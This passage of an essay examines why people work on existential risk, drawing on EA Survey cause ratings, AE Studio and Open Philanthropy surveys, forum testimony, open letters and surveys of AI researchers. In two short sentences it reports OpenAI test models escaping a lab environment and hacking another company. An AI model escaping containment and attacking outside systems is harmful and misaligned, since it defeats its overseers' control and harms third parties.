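Even so, if the same people answered both questions, the gap between 64% and 46% means that at least 18% of respondents gave a longtermist-labelled cause their highest rating without agreeing that the long-term future matters most. The true share is higher if anyone who agreed gave none of these causes their highest rating. The survey didn't record why people gave these ratings without agreeing. Some may be longtermists of the weaker kind, while others may fear for people alive today or want humanity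 to continue for its own sake.

### The 2024 survey

Sleegers and Moss opened the next survey on 9 December 2024 with *Please Take the EA Survey 2024* (2024), and about 1,850 people rated the causes. It appears to be the latest survey, because as of June 2026 the list of posts by Moss, who leads Rethink Priorities' survey work, had no results from a newer one. The team had said it would run the next full survey in 2026.

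Responses to the statement about the long-term future again fell into two clusters, and the average was close to neutral. Average agreement was about a tenth of a point lower than in 2022 on a five-point scale.

AI risk had risen to tie with global health and poverty as the highest-rated cause. About 70% of respondents rated each a top or near-top priority. AI risk was a top priority for 35%, and global health and poverty for 30%. *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?*, Ballan's summary for Rethink Priorities, reports that 62% rated biosecurity a top or near-top priority.

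AI risk gained support but longtermism did not, as we would expect if people had become more worried about AI without changing their moral views. But the sample was nearly 40% smaller than in 2022, and the people who stopped answering may have had different views from those who stayed.

The 2024 survey also asked people to divide the movement's resources among four categories. On average, they gave 35.0% to "Longtermist (including global catastrophic risks)", 36.6% to near-term causes that help humans, 24.3% to near-term causes that help animals, and 10.0% to everything else. These averages total about 106%, so they are only approximate shares of a single budget.

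People's answers depended much more on how involved they were in effective altruism than on their age, gender or ethnicity. Those who described themselves as highly engaged gave 38.9% to longtermist causes and 29.6% to near-term human causes, while less engaged respondents gave 29.7% and 45.8%, respectively.

It isn't clear whether involvement in effective altruism makes people more longtermist. In the 2019 survey, Rethink Priorities found that 42% of respondents had switched causes since joining the movement. Of those, 57% had moved away from global poverty, and 54% had moved towards the long-term future and existential risk. But people who dislike longtermism may also leave, which would make the remaining group more longtermist on average even if nobody had changed their mind. In 2019, differing cause preferences were the second most common reason respondents gave for a decline in their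 interest in effective altruism.

The measure of engagement may also favour longtermists. A commenter on Jamie E and Moss's work pointed out that it partly reflects whether someone works for an effective altruist organisation. A doctor who fights malaria for a health ministry could be just as committed and still count as less engaged. Moss agreed that engagement isn't the same as commitment, but replied that the pattern also holds for other measures. For example, respondents who had taken the Giving What We Can pledge favoured longtermist causes more than others did.

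### AI risk differs from pandemics and nuclear war

The most informative result comes from comparing people's moral and philosophical views with how they rated causes. In 2022, people who agreed with one of the following four statements tended to agree with the others.

| Statement | Agreed | Disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| I am comfortable supporting work that has a low chance of success but a large possible impact | 66% | 19% |
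| Effects on the very long-term future matter most | 46% | 37% |
| I am roughly neutral about risk, even if I become more likely to achieve nothing | 37% | 41% |
| Most of the future's expected value lies in the experiences of digital minds or other non-biological beings | 27% | 43% |

People who agreed with these statements rated AI risk higher, and global poverty and climate change lower. Their ratings of biosecurity and nuclear security differed much less from everyone else's. Ballan also reports little relationship between these ideas and priority for biosecurity or nuclear security in 2024. So a respondent who rated biosecurity highly was about as likely to reject longtermism as anyone else in the sample.

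The simplest explanation is that people can fear a pandemic or a nuclear war without having a theory about the far future. Ratings of both causes rose sharply between 2020 and 2022. Jamie E and Moss suggest that COVID-19 and the war in Ukraine may have been responsible, and neither event gave people a new reason to care about those living a million years from now.

In 2022, by contrast, nobody had lived through an AI catastrophe, so people who worried about one had to rely more on argument. The arguments may have appealed most to people already comfortable with unusual ideas and long odds. In 2024, respondents who rated AI risk highly were also less willing to defer to mainstream experts. That view about whom to believe could lead someone to worry about AI whether she cares most about her children or about the next billion years.

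Two other explanations would make the result less interesting. One is that biosecurity ratings vary too little to have a strong relationship with anything else. In 2024, 47% of respondents gave biosecurity the same rating, "near-top priority". The other is that longtermism both raises and lowers these ratings, and the two effects could cancel out. A longtermist has an extra reason to prevent pandemics, but she may also agree with Hutchinson that humanity would probably survive one, and so rate biosecurity below AI.

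In any of these cases, support for biosecurity is almost no evidence of whether a person is a longtermist, and support for AI safety is only slightly better evidence.

### A correlation of .55

Jamie E and Moss also averaged each person's agreement with the four statements and compared that average with a score for how much the person favoured longtermist causes. The correlation was .55, on a scale where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

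That is a fairly strong relationship for survey data. If both measures followed a bell curve, about 69% of the people above the median in agreement with the four ideas would also be above the median in favouring longtermist causes, compared with 50% if there were no relationship. Agreement with the four ideas accounts for about 30% of the variation in the score (.55 squared is about .30).

The 30% figure is not the share of effective altruists who are longtermists, or the share of anyone's motive that comes from longtermism. The other 70% shouldn't be attributed to fear for people alive today, either. Some of it is noise, because people round their answers, interpret causes differently, or change their minds from one week to the next.

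Only one of the four statements is directly about whether the long-term future matters most. Moss said that this statement by itself had a correlation of .457 with the score, which accounts for about 21% of the variation. He found that comfort with low-probability, high-impact work predicted the score about equally well. But someone who counts only people who exist today can also be comfortable with a low chance of success, and might, for example, support research that has a 1% chance of preventing a pandemic.

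The score also measures a preference between causes rather than support for preventing existential risk. It is each person's average rating of AI risk, biosecurity, nuclear security and other existential risks, minus their average rating of global poverty and mental health. Two people who both give the existential risks an average of 4 would score 1 and 2 if they gave poverty and mental health averages of 3 and 2, respectively. Since people who agreed with the four ideas tended to rate global poverty lower, some of the correlation comes from their ratings of poverty.

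The correlation also doesn't show which came first. One student might read about longtermism and decide to work on AI. Another might start out afraid of AI, join a community where most people discuss the long-term future, and come to accept longtermism. The two students could give identical answers in a survey five years later.

### The dispute over the longtermist label

A commenter on Jamie E and Moss, JWS, objected to dividing causes into longtermist and neartermist. JWS argued that longtermism is a justification for working on a cause, and that almost any cause can have several justifications. Someone with a person-affecting view might work on nuclear risk because the world has come close to nuclear war several times. An economist might try to speed up growth in poor countries because the benefits compound over generations. JWS worried that readers would see the labels, miss the footnotes,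 and draw conclusions the data didn't support.

Moss agreed with much of this. The footnotes already included the caveat that people might support these causes for reasons other than longtermism. But he wanted to keep some grouping, because people who rate one of these causes highly tend to rate the others highly too. He also thought that "longtermist" was the established term and that no alternative was obviously better. "Existential risk", for example, would leave out broader work to improve the long-term future.

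He added that he thought differences in support for the two groups had more to do with people's views about evidence than with their attitudes to the near or distant future. This is a striking concession, since it means that the person who leads the survey doubts that longtermism is the main thing separating longtermist causes from the others. JWS listed some replacement names that other people had proposed, including "bed-nets vs light-cone". (A light-cone, in this context, is the part of the universe that humanity could ever reach.)

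The dispute came up again after Rethink Priorities published its 2024 results. A commenter whose reasoning was much like Alexander's asked why AI risk should count as a longtermist cause when many effective altruists expect a catastrophe within ten years.

Moss replied that the 2024 report hadn't classified any individual cause as longtermist. He also tested the commenter's suggestion that people who prioritise AI mostly care about the near term, in which case they might put their resources into the near-term categories. People who rated AI risk highly allocated almost twice as much as others to the longtermist category, and less to the near-term ones. They were also more likely to agree that the long-term future matters most.

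The first of these findings is weak evidence, because the longtermist category was called "Longtermist (including global catastrophic risks)". Someone who expects AI to kill her family in 2032 would naturally give resources to that category, since an AI takeover is a global catastrophic risk and the other categories suggest malaria or factory farming. In a smaller survey a year earlier, which used more neutral names for the causes, respondents gave AI and other existential risks a total of 39% of resources. The longtermist category received a similar share, 35%, in 2024, so many people may have read "longtermist" as another word for existential risk.

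The second finding is better evidence because it relies on what people said about the future rather than on the name of a category. It shows that longtermism is more common among people who prioritise AI than among those who don't. But the commenter could still be right about many of the people who prioritise AI. Suppose 60% of people who call AI a top priority are longtermists, compared with 35% of everyone else. There would be a real correlation, but 40% of the people who prioritise AI would still have some other reason for doing so.

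### AE Studio's surveys

A second pair of surveys seemed to show much less enthusiasm for longtermism. In 2024, AE Studio, an organisation that works on AI alignment, surveyed about 250 effective altruists and 125 alignment researchers. It recruited participants mostly through posts on two forums and donated $40 to charity for each eligible response. Its *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* reported that effective altruists had "lukewarm views about longtermism".

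They rated AI risk as less promising than global health and animal welfare, but it still averaged 3.84 out of 5, where 4 meant "somewhat promising". They also answered two questions about longtermist causes as a group, and the table compares these answers with those from the EA Survey.

| Survey | Statement | Agreed | Disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| EA Survey, 2020 | An earlier statement of longtermism | 68.5% | 17.7% |
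| EA Survey, 2022 | Effects on the very long-term future matter most | 46% | 37% |
| AE Studio, 2024 | The movement's shift towards longtermist causes was positive | about 30% | about 35% |
| AE Studio, 2024 | Longtermist causes should be the movement's primary focus | about 25% | about 45% |

The questions in the table differ, so the fall in agreement from top to bottom is not a trend. Someone can believe that the long-term future matters most and still want the movement to spend heavily on malaria, perhaps because they aren't certain they are right.

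Moss criticised AE Studio's conclusion, partly because his own surveys were much larger. His 2022 data included more than 500 people who worked for effective altruist organisations and about 800 who did direct work on a cause, and both groups gave AI risk and biosecurity the highest priority. He also thought that "promising" was a poor measure, because people can call every cause promising, and the word may suggest something new and undeveloped. On the shift towards longtermism, he argued that someone could support longtermist causes but think that the movement had handled the change badly, or that other people should make up their own minds. He interpreted the lukewarm average that AE Studio reported as a split between two camps.

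AE Studio replied that it had asked different questions of a different group. It had sought people who spent more than five hours a week on a cause, whereas the EA Survey is open to anyone with even a loose connection to the movement. Moss answered that this couldn't explain the different results, because the most involved people in his data were the most longtermist.

A more important difference between the samples is probably that AE Studio designed its survey of effective altruists for people who did not do technical alignment research, and surveyed alignment researchers separately. The first survey therefore left out many of the people most likely to rate AI risk highly. This alone could have put AI below global health in the results, even if the movement as a whole ranked AI first.

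Moss has the better case about which causes committed effective altruists prioritise. But in both surveys, fewer than half of respondents would endorse a strong statement in favour of longtermism, and Moss accepted that at least a significant minority thought the movement had gone too far towards AI and the long term. In its heading on the Effective Altruism Forum, AE Studio now describes effective altruists as "not collectively aligned" about longtermism, which fits both sets of data.

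AE Studio also asked respondents to guess how the rest of the community would answer. Respondents expected more than 40% to agree with each statement about longtermist causes, and they greatly overestimated how promising others would find AI risk. They seem to have mistaken the views of the movement's largest funders for those of its members. This is a reason to be careful with insiders' impressions, including Beard and Torres's estimate of how common longtermism is among existential risk scholars. Beard and Torres were describing a different group, but they could have made the same mistake.

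The alignment researchers are closer to the people in question, those who work on existential risk. AE Studio's main findings about them concern technical research, forecasts and personality. Most did not expect AGI within five years, and about two-thirds supported pausing or greatly slowing AI development. They also scored lower than the effective altruists on a measure of how much they value compassion. These findings don't explain why they chose the work. Most were under 30, so even those who thought AGI was decades away could expect to be alive when it arrived.

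### Why ratings don't reveal motives

A cause rating reflects both what a person values and what she believes about the world. Two people who care only about those alive today will rate AI risk very differently if one thinks AI has a 20% chance of killing everyone and the other thinks the chance is 0.1%. A committed longtermist will rate AI risk low if she expects alignment to be easy. The biologist and the doctor from the earlier example want to stop the same pandemics for different reasons, but their ratings could match on every cause.

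Respondents are also rating what effective altruists should prioritise, which is not always what they themselves want to work on. Someone might give nuclear security a 3 because governments already spend a lot on it, but still be very worried about nuclear war.

About 600 people took the smaller survey between December 2023 and January 2024, and its questions bore a little more directly on people's reasons. Jamie E and Moss report that most respondents said the movement's abstract ideas drew them in more than its specific causes did. Of the respondents, 57% thought they would probably have joined even if the movement hadn't been significantly involved in the causes that most interested them at the time, while 32% thought they probably wouldn't have. But "do the most good" is also an abstract idea, and it can lead a person to protect either the far future or the people around her.

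### Who is missing

Nobody knows how many effective altruists there are or what they are like as a group, so nobody can check whether EA Survey respondents are typical. Rethink Priorities' *Demographics* warns that many people don't respond and that response rates probably differ between groups. Very few respondents to *EA Survey 2020* reported the lowest level of engagement, but the researchers expect the community has more such people than the survey reaches.

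This probably makes the movement look more longtermist than it is. In 2022, about 55% of respondents were highly engaged. Among them, 47% gave their highest rating to longtermist-labelled causes but no neartermist ones, and 13% did the reverse. Among less engaged respondents, the figures were 26% and 31%. If only a quarter of all effective altruists are highly engaged, the longtermist lead across the movement would shrink from about 17 percentage points to about 5. If fewer than about 13% were, neartermist causes would be ahead.

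A bigger problem is that these surveys cover effective altruists in general, while the question is about people who work on existential risk. In 2024, only 29% of respondents said their main way of doing good was to work full time on an important cause, and for many of them that cause would have been poverty or animals. Most respondents who rated AI risk therefore did not work on it themselves.

Many people who work on these risks have no connection with effective altruism. They include arms control officials, virologists who track new diseases, and engineers who came to AI safety through their jobs. They had little reason to fill in a survey addressed to a movement they don't belong to. They probably care less about the far future than effective altruists do, and if so, the surveys overstate how common the future-potential motive is in the field as a whole.

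## What do people who work on these risks say moves them?

People who work on existential risk have talked about their reasons in surveys, interviews, forum posts and public letters, usually while answering some other question, such as how they found the field or what they expect AI to do. Those who do say what moves them tend to give several reasons at once. These include fear of dying and hope for a good future, but also curiosity and status, which have little to do with how many people might die or how long humanity might last.

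### Open Philanthropy's survey

Between September and November 2020, the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy surveyed about 200 people, most of whom did longtermist work or were interested in it. Eli Rose explains in *Introduction & Takeaways* that the foundation wanted to know what had helped these people get involved, so that it could make better grants. The survey's basic question was "What was important in your journey towards longtermist priority work?"

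That question is about how people came to this work. A respondent could answer "my university group" whether she joined it out of fear for her parents or because the thought of another billion years of history excited her.

Respondents credited 34 organisations, pieces of writing and groups with increasing the good they expected to do. Organisations received 60–70% of the credit, writing 20–30%, and meetup groups and discussion platforms 10–20%. When the measure also included direct contact with particular people, such as advice or an introduction, those people received about 30% of the credit. On average, respondents had first heard of effective altruism or related ideas at age 20.

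The strongest influences included 80,000 Hours, university groups, and the writings of Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Singer. We can't infer from Bostrom's place on the list that newcomers inherit the founders' hopes for a vast future, because readers may take different ideas from the same book. Someone can finish *Superintelligence* simply afraid of being killed, and Singer is best known for arguing that rich people should give more to the poor.

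Open Philanthropy also mostly invited people whom its staff or their advisers knew and expected to do unusually valuable work, so a virologist who had never met a longtermist had almost no chance of taking part. Rose describes the results as "primarily data about success stories", because they include very few people who started towards this work and then gave it up. If sceptics of longtermism give up this work more often than others, the results will underrepresent them for this reason too.

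The results mention motivation in one place. In *Open Phil EA/LT Survey 2020* (2021), Rose, a member of the funder's staff, sorted respondents by the kind of work they seemed likely to do. Rose then split the leftover category into longtermist and non-longtermist according to what Rose judged the motivation for the work to be.

### Interviews about AI risk

For *Big Picture AI Safety*, a researcher interviewed 17 AI safety experts between March 2023 and February 2024. The researcher asked when human-level AI might arrive, how it might cause an existential catastrophe, what could prevent one, and what mistakes the field had made, but did not ask why the experts had chosen this work.

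Their answers do show what they feared. Seven accepted, to some degree, the scenario of a misaligned AI taking over, and two explicitly disagreed with it. Some worried more about instability, extreme inequality, or people gradually losing influence over their own institutions. Most understood an existential catastrophe much as Ord does, as the loss of humanity's potential.

It is tempting to conclude that they care mainly about that potential. But they were explaining a technical term, not what moved them.

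The sample also leaves out anyone from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an influential AI safety organisation that Yudkowsky co-founded. The interviewer approached the institute, but nobody was available. Its researchers are unusually pessimistic about whether anyone will survive advanced AI, so they might have talked more about the prospect of their own deaths.

A doctoral student in organisational psychology at Boston College sought current and former AI safety researchers for confidential interviews about how they find meaning and motivation in their work despite obstacles such as pessimism and a lack of feedback. The results don't appear to be public. They may also explain how people keep going in the job, which could be quite different from why they took it.

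### Getting up in the morning

Someone on the Effective Altruism Forum asked people working on existential risks what motivates them, suggesting curiosity, social motives such as status or teamwork, and "deeply internalized consequences". The last option included both fear of death and a deep wish for a good future, so anyone who chose it could have had either of the two main motives.

Only five people posted answers. One claimed to be moved 50% by status, 45% by intellectual curiosity and 5% by the consequences, then admitted to "sort of joking" and said seriously that their motivation has several parts. This person believes in general that the research is important, starts work each day because they have decided to, and thinks about what is at stake mainly when their motivation runs out. Remembering that respected people consider the research important also helps them.

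Another person felt perhaps a quarter of the way to being emotionally driven to prevent the worst AI failures, and wished to be more driven. Many people would probably recognise the experience of deciding that a problem matters more than anything else but not yet feeling that strongly about it.

These answers suggest that people need one reason to choose a field and another to do the work from day to day. A researcher might have chosen AI safety because she valued a vast future, but now go to the office because she likes the puzzles and her colleagues. If she stopped believing in the value of that future, she might not notice any difference for months, but when her contract ended she might move to another field with equally good puzzles.

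### Fear of dying young

The clearest statement of personal fear is a post from July 2022, *My Most Likely Reason to Die Young is AI X-Risk*, by the pseudonymous AISafetyIsNotLongtermist. The author, a 23-year-old man in the United Kingdom, calculated his chance of dying from AI in the next 30 years:

1. Cotra's forecast gave about an even chance that transformative AI would arrive in that time.
2. The researcher Joseph Carlsmith had estimated a 7.9% chance of an existential catastrophe if it did.
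3. Combining the two gave the author a 3.7% chance of dying from AI.
4. British mortality tables gave him a 5.3% chance of dying from ordinary causes.

So if he died in those 30 years, there was a 41% chance that AI would be the cause (3.7 out of 9). The tables combine all ordinary causes of death, so by this estimate AI was far more likely to kill him than any one of them.

A commenter pointed out that Carlsmith's estimate includes catastrophes in which humans lose power but survive, so it overstates the risk of death. The author also said that his numbers could be far too high, because hardly anyone outside effective altruism had seriously tried to estimate them. But he thought that his readers mostly believed the two estimates already and hadn't considered what they implied about their own lives.

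He wrote that the risk is "directly personal" and threatens his loved ones and his community as well as himself. But he thought self-interest probably couldn't justify the work. The work appealed instead to his sense of virtue and duty, because he would be working directly on something that threatens most people alive.

In a later comment on the post, he said he chose its title as an "emotionally visceral" way to show that AI safety matters to people alive today. He seems to have had a real fear and picked the most striking way to present it to readers who he thought talked too much about longtermism.

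Some of those readers disliked it. One felt queasy about telling people in detail that they might die, and feared that doing so would make them less playful and imaginative thinkers. Another worried about the mental health of young effective altruists. If fear has these effects, people may avoid dwelling on it even when it first brought them to the work.

### Hope, family and stranger reasons

Hope for the future can also be hope for oneself. Another pseudonymous forum writer modelled how their own life might end, and estimated a 35% chance of dying because AI was unsafe and a 43% chance of surviving to see science solve ageing. This person has much to gain from safe AI even if nobody else is ever born, so knowing whether they were hopeful or afraid would tell us very little about whether they were a longtermist.

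People who work on these risks mention care for their families less often than one might expect. It does come up in a discussion of *Psychology of AI doomers and AI optimists*, where a commenter found that "everyone dies" motivates people less than the death of one particular person they love. ("Doomer" is a common and often insulting name for someone who thinks AI will probably end in disaster.) The piece is a conversation between Joep Meindertsma, who founded PauseAI, a group that campaigns and protests for a pause in AI development, and Igor Ivanov, a psychotherapist who helps people working on AI safety.

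The same commenter often hears people say that they have lived their lives, or even that they are too selfish to care enough about their children. Their answers show that people can believe in the danger and still not be afraid, or not act on their fear. Because these people aren't working on the problem, their answers don't explain what moves those who are.

Meindertsma and Ivanov warn that they are both doomers, and so find it easier to see wishful thinking in optimists than in people like themselves. Meindertsma's work is better evidence of how strongly he feels than of what motivates him. A person could organise protests for years out of love for a daughter, or because quadrillions of people might otherwise never exist.

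Some reasons fit neither main motive. In *Prometheus's Shortform*, the writer Prometheus describes hating crowded, fashionable industries and leaving cryptocurrency because of the hype. AI alignment appealed because almost nobody had heard of it, and Prometheus was happy to do work that the rest of the world might never appreciate.

Another person, who answered the forum question about getting up in the morning, is mostly concerned with astronomical suffering. They think there is some chance that consciousness continues after death, and that donating to prevent such suffering might reduce their own risk of ending up in something like hell. They call this "extreme longtermist self-interest". Like people who fear dying young, they are afraid for themselves, but the future they fear may be millions of years away.

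This testimony is the most direct evidence of people's motives, but also the hardest to generalise from. It comes from a handful of people who like to write about their motives online, most of whom care enough about effective altruism or AI to use forums about them. It can show that a motive exists in the field, but not whether 5% or 50% of people share it.

### What a signature shows

Far more people have signed public letters about AI than have described their motives on a forum. In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute published a letter calling for a six-month pause in training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest released model. The institute is concerned about existential risk, and many readers assumed the signatories were too.

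Struckman and Kupiec (2023), two students at MIT, checked this assumption in *Why They're Worried*. They emailed 143 early signatories, received contributions from 37, and interviewed 21. A large majority did not expect the apocalyptic outcomes that parts of the letter described. Many were more worried about misinformation, lost jobs or the power of a few companies. The computer scientist Moshe Vardi signed even though he "disagreed with almost every line". Almost nobody expected a pause, and several signed to get the attention of regulators and the public.

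The students' paper is not peer-reviewed, and three-quarters of the people the students contacted didn't contribute, but 37 answers are enough to show that people with very different worries signed the same letter. Those who signed it wanted it to succeed, or at least to be noticed.

Two years later, the Future of Life Institute organised a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it can be safe. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65*, more than 50,000 people signed, including five Nobel laureates, religious leaders, and public figures from the political left and right. The signatories probably do not all have the same view of population ethics.

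In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies released *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately pacing automated AI research. The signatories write that AI might advance "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems", but that it could also help create "a dramatically better future". They mention neither extinction nor future generations, so people moved by the value of a vast future or by the wish to prevent extinction could sign comfortably, as could people worried only about cyberattacks.

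In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the blogger Zvi says he would have preferred the letter to be more explicit about existential risks, but thinks leaving them out helped it succeed by letting people sign without endorsing any particular view of the danger. He also says that many employees are terrified, and calls the letter strong evidence of support for "us all not dying". But the signatures can't show that people fear extinction if the letter's wording let them sign without fearing it.

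On 28 July, akrolsmir (2026) copied the list of people who had signed *Pacing the Frontier*. The copy has 1,134 signatories, of whom 267 are anonymous and 70 (about 6%) left a public comment. The commenters may have been the people most comfortable explaining themselves.

Their comments are mostly about policy. Gold (2026), in *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*, quotes John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, who wanted people to know that others also saw a possible need for coordination. *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, in The Decoder, reports that Danny Sawyer of Google thinks pacing might do more harm than good, but signed because he prefers a plan to a panicked reaction. Dawn Song of Meta wrote about AI agents that can find and exploit weaknesses in real software. A week earlier, OpenAI had disclosed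 an example, in which two of its test models escaped a lab environment and hacked another company.

Shantanu Jain of OpenAI came closest to expressing a view about humanity as a whole. In The Indian Express' *OpenAI, Google, Meta staff sign letter calling for mechanisms*, he says that companies and countries have an interest in going as fast as possible, even if it is better for humanity that the future does "not arrive all at once". A longtermist might say this, but so might anyone who remembers struggling to adjust to earlier new technology.

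### Leaving a company

A researcher who resigns in protest may give up a large salary, shares in the company and the chance to work on the most advanced systems, which makes her harder to suspect of posing than someone who only signs a letter. But her sacrifice shows only that she has some strong motive. She could be afraid for her children, loyal to future generations or angry with her manager, and she probably wouldn't mention the anger in public.

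She may also be unable to speak freely. In 2024, current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published a letter asking for protection from retaliation when they raise concerns about AI's "serious risks". South China Morning Post's *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections* reports their complaint that broad confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing their concerns. These agreements limit evidence about what companies did more than evidence about motives, because an employee can say she wants her family to live without revealing company secrets. But someone who must choose her words carefully is likely to use a general phrase like "serious risks", which fits both main motives.

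### AI researchers in general

Most people who do AI research don't work on existential risk, and few of them say it is what worries them most. In *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026), O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues at University College London report on a survey they ran in June and July 2024. They sorted 3,718 answers to the question "What one thing most worries you about AI?" by topic.

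| Main worry | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% |
| Misuse | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% |
| Effects on jobs | 7.1% |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% |
| Existential risk | 3.4% |
| Advanced AI | 2.0% |
| Safety in general | 1.6% |
| Disempowerment of humans | 1.0% |

The widely quoted 3% is therefore correct, and represents about 126 people. But it doesn't include everyone who worries about losing control of AI, because the researchers counted alignment and disempowerment separately. Adding the last five rows gives 12%. The real total is probably lower, since some answers had more than one label and some of those about advanced AI or general safety had little to do with catastrophe.

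The question also asked for a single worry, so a researcher who thought misinformation was certain and extinction had a 5% chance might well write "misinformation", even if she considered extinction much worse. Only 7.6% of the people invited began the survey, and about 5% finished it. The answers are from mid-2024, before AI agents broke out of a test and attacked another company.

O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that researchers tend to see AI as a normal technology whose dangers come mostly from how people use it. This seems right for their sample, although researchers' answers, like cause ratings, depend on beliefs as well as values. Among researchers who think AGI is inevitable, 5% named existential risk or alignment, compared with 1% of those who don't.

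The survey does give a reason not to treat AI safety researchers as typical of their profession. People who give up other research to prevent an AI catastrophe have unusual expectations, but they could still have quite ordinary feelings about dying.

### People who build AI

The journalist Jasmine Sun has interviewed researchers at the leading AI companies off the record, often for an hour each. She described her findings in a podcast interview with Qureshi (2026), *Jasmine Sun on what the people building AI really believe*. Most of the researchers build AI rather than work on making it safe, but they face the same possible futures as people in AI safety, and some think their technology might kill everyone.

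Many believe that AI could cure all diseases and make everybody rich, and that this would justify the harm it does in the meantime. Many think someone will build superintelligence whatever they do, so they may as well be there to influence it. Others expect AI to take most people's jobs and want to make enough money first to protect themselves and their families.

The wish to protect one's family can lead a person to build AI faster as well as to make it safer. For the sake of their children, an engineer who worries about extinction might move to a safety team, while one who worries about unemployment might take the best-paid job she can find.

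A smaller group doesn't mind if AIs replace humans in running the world, or would even prefer it. One influential person told Sun that he was much more interested in what AIs will do with each other in a thousand years than in what happens to humans next year. He cares about the distant future, but wouldn't necessarily want to prevent human extinction. Sun doesn't think this view is common inside the companies.

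The wish for status might also draw people into AI safety in some places and keep them out in others. Nanda enjoys being around effective altruists partly because they make AI safety feel high-status. Sun says "doomer" is the lowest-status thing a person can be in Silicon Valley, and she thinks this discourages some young people from working on safety, though technical safety research is less affected.

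People may be more honest off the record. Few of them would probably tell a newspaper under their own names that they mainly want to get rich before everyone else loses their job. But nobody can check the conversations or count how many people gave each answer.

### Why self-reports mislead

People usually give reasons that their audience will respect. Wanting to save your own life can sound selfish to altruists, and newspaper readers may think it mad to want to fill other galaxies with happy minds. A researcher might therefore write about jobs and cyberattacks in an open letter, but about her own death only under a pseudonym.

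There is a little evidence that people are reluctant to talk about dying. AISafetyIsNotLongtermist hid his name because he didn't want this kind of post to appear when people searched for him. The writer who estimated a 35% chance of dying from unsafe AI did the same, because trusted friends felt strongly that using a real name was a bad idea. Neither said that the fear was embarrassing, and they may have been more worried about looking eccentric. But if people find it easier to admit such fears anonymously, statements under real names will make reasons concerning people alive today look rarer than they are.

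People can also learn their reasons from whoever recruited them. Sun says that the leading AI companies have spent the past five years emphasising the risks of AI to attract talented staff and investors. A new employee who says she joined because of those risks may be repeating what the company told recruits. She may still mean it, because people often come to believe the reasons they hear every day.

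Memory creates a similar problem. Rose thinks most of the influences in Open Philanthropy's survey date from 2015 to 2018, so people were often describing events from two to five years earlier. A student might have gone to her university group in 2016 because a friend was going, read Bostrom the next year, and had a job at a longtermist organisation by 2020. Asked what had been important, she would probably mention Bostrom before her friend. She might also remember having always cared about the far future, because that now seems the obvious reason to be there.

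People who have left the field can sometimes see their motives more clearly. One person who had considered a career in AI safety later decided that their belief in AI risk had come mostly from biased thinking, including a flattering picture of their own importance. That account could be biased too, since people who change their minds have a reason to think badly of their old views. But it describes a motive that people still in the field would find hard to admit or even notice.

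It would probably help to ask people what they would choose instead of why they do the work. An interviewer could ask a safety researcher whether she would stay in her job if AI couldn't kill anyone for another 150 years. If she says yes, she can't be doing it only for people alive today. The interviewer could then ask whether she would stay if AI might kill everyone within 20 years, but humanity would die out naturally soon afterwards anyway. A researcher who cares only about a vast future would have no reason to stay. Her answers would still be guesses about herself, but it would be harder for her to pick the respectable answer because it isn't obvious which one that is.

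## Has the balance of motives changed since 2022?

Since 2022, organisations that used to describe their work as longtermist have started to talk about global catastrophic risks. Meanwhile, some committed longtermists have turned from preventing extinction to asking who will hold power in a world with advanced AI, and how good that world will be.

These shifts in what organisations say and what longtermists work on don't necessarily reflect changes in motive, even though the first seems to be towards preventing extinction and the second away from it. An organisation can stop mentioning the far future without anyone in it changing their mind, and a longtermist can stop working on extinction because of what she has learned about AI. The extinction-prevention motive has probably become more common in the field since 2022, mainly because new people have joined, but nobody seems to have measured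 it.

### Zabel's memo

Claire Zabel led the team at Open Philanthropy that tried to bring more people into longtermist work. In July 2022 she wrote a memo for a retreat, and she published it the following June as *EA and Longtermism* (Zabel, 2023). She argued that recruiters who put existential risk first should talk less about effective altruism and longtermism, and more about the risk itself and how soon new technology might transform the world.

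Many of her colleagues had come to the work through effective altruism, heard arguments about the size of the future, and then decided to reduce existential risk. By 2022, she wrote, many of them were "in practice, primarily concerned about imminent x-risk". She asked them to imagine waking up with no memory of how they got there and hearing about the risks for the first time. She doubted that they would see moral philosophy as the best way to recruit help. She thought they would be more likely to tell people that they and their loved ones might die because a small group was being reckless with technology.

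Nanda and Alexander had given similar advice, but Zabel was more interested in people whose reasons had nothing to do with effective altruism. She pointed out that people with no interest in the movement already do much of the valuable work on global health and farmed animals.

The strongest counterargument she could think of was that she knew relatively few people working full time on AI or biosecurity who had joined because of the existential-risk frame alone. When she published the memo, she added that this had seemed truer in 2022 than in 2023. She was well placed to notice because recruitment was her job, but she and her colleagues had spent most of the previous decade recruiting with effective altruist ideas, and anyone put off by those ideas was less likely to meet her. Her admission is therefore good evidence about who was in her part of the field in 2022, but weak evidence about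 whom a different message could have attracted.

Zabel thought longtermism had mattered more when the risks seemed unlikely or far away. Since then, AI had visibly improved, and COVID-19 had made engineered pandemics easier to imagine. People who once needed the argument about future generations to justify working on a remote danger don't need it for one they expect within ten years. But they may still believe the argument, so if they stop mentioning it, their values haven't necessarily changed.

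A commenter, Nick Laing, predicted that people would agree with warnings about extinction but that very few would devote their lives to preventing it. He thought movements last when they have a rich philosophy behind them, and suggested testing his view by starting a group without recruiting any effective altruists. If he is right, fear for people alive today could be common among sympathisers but rare among those who work on existential risk.

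### New names for the work

By November 2023, Barnes (2023), in *Tom Barnes's Quick takes*, had noticed several changes of label in about six months:

- Open Philanthropy had renamed its EA Community Growth (Longtermism) team "GCR Capacity Building", where GCR stands for global catastrophic risk.
- Giving What We Can had called its new fund for this cause "Risk and Resilience", with the goal of reducing global catastrophic risks.
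- The Longtermism Fund, which Giving What We Can ran with the grant-maker Longview, had become the Emerging Challenges Fund.

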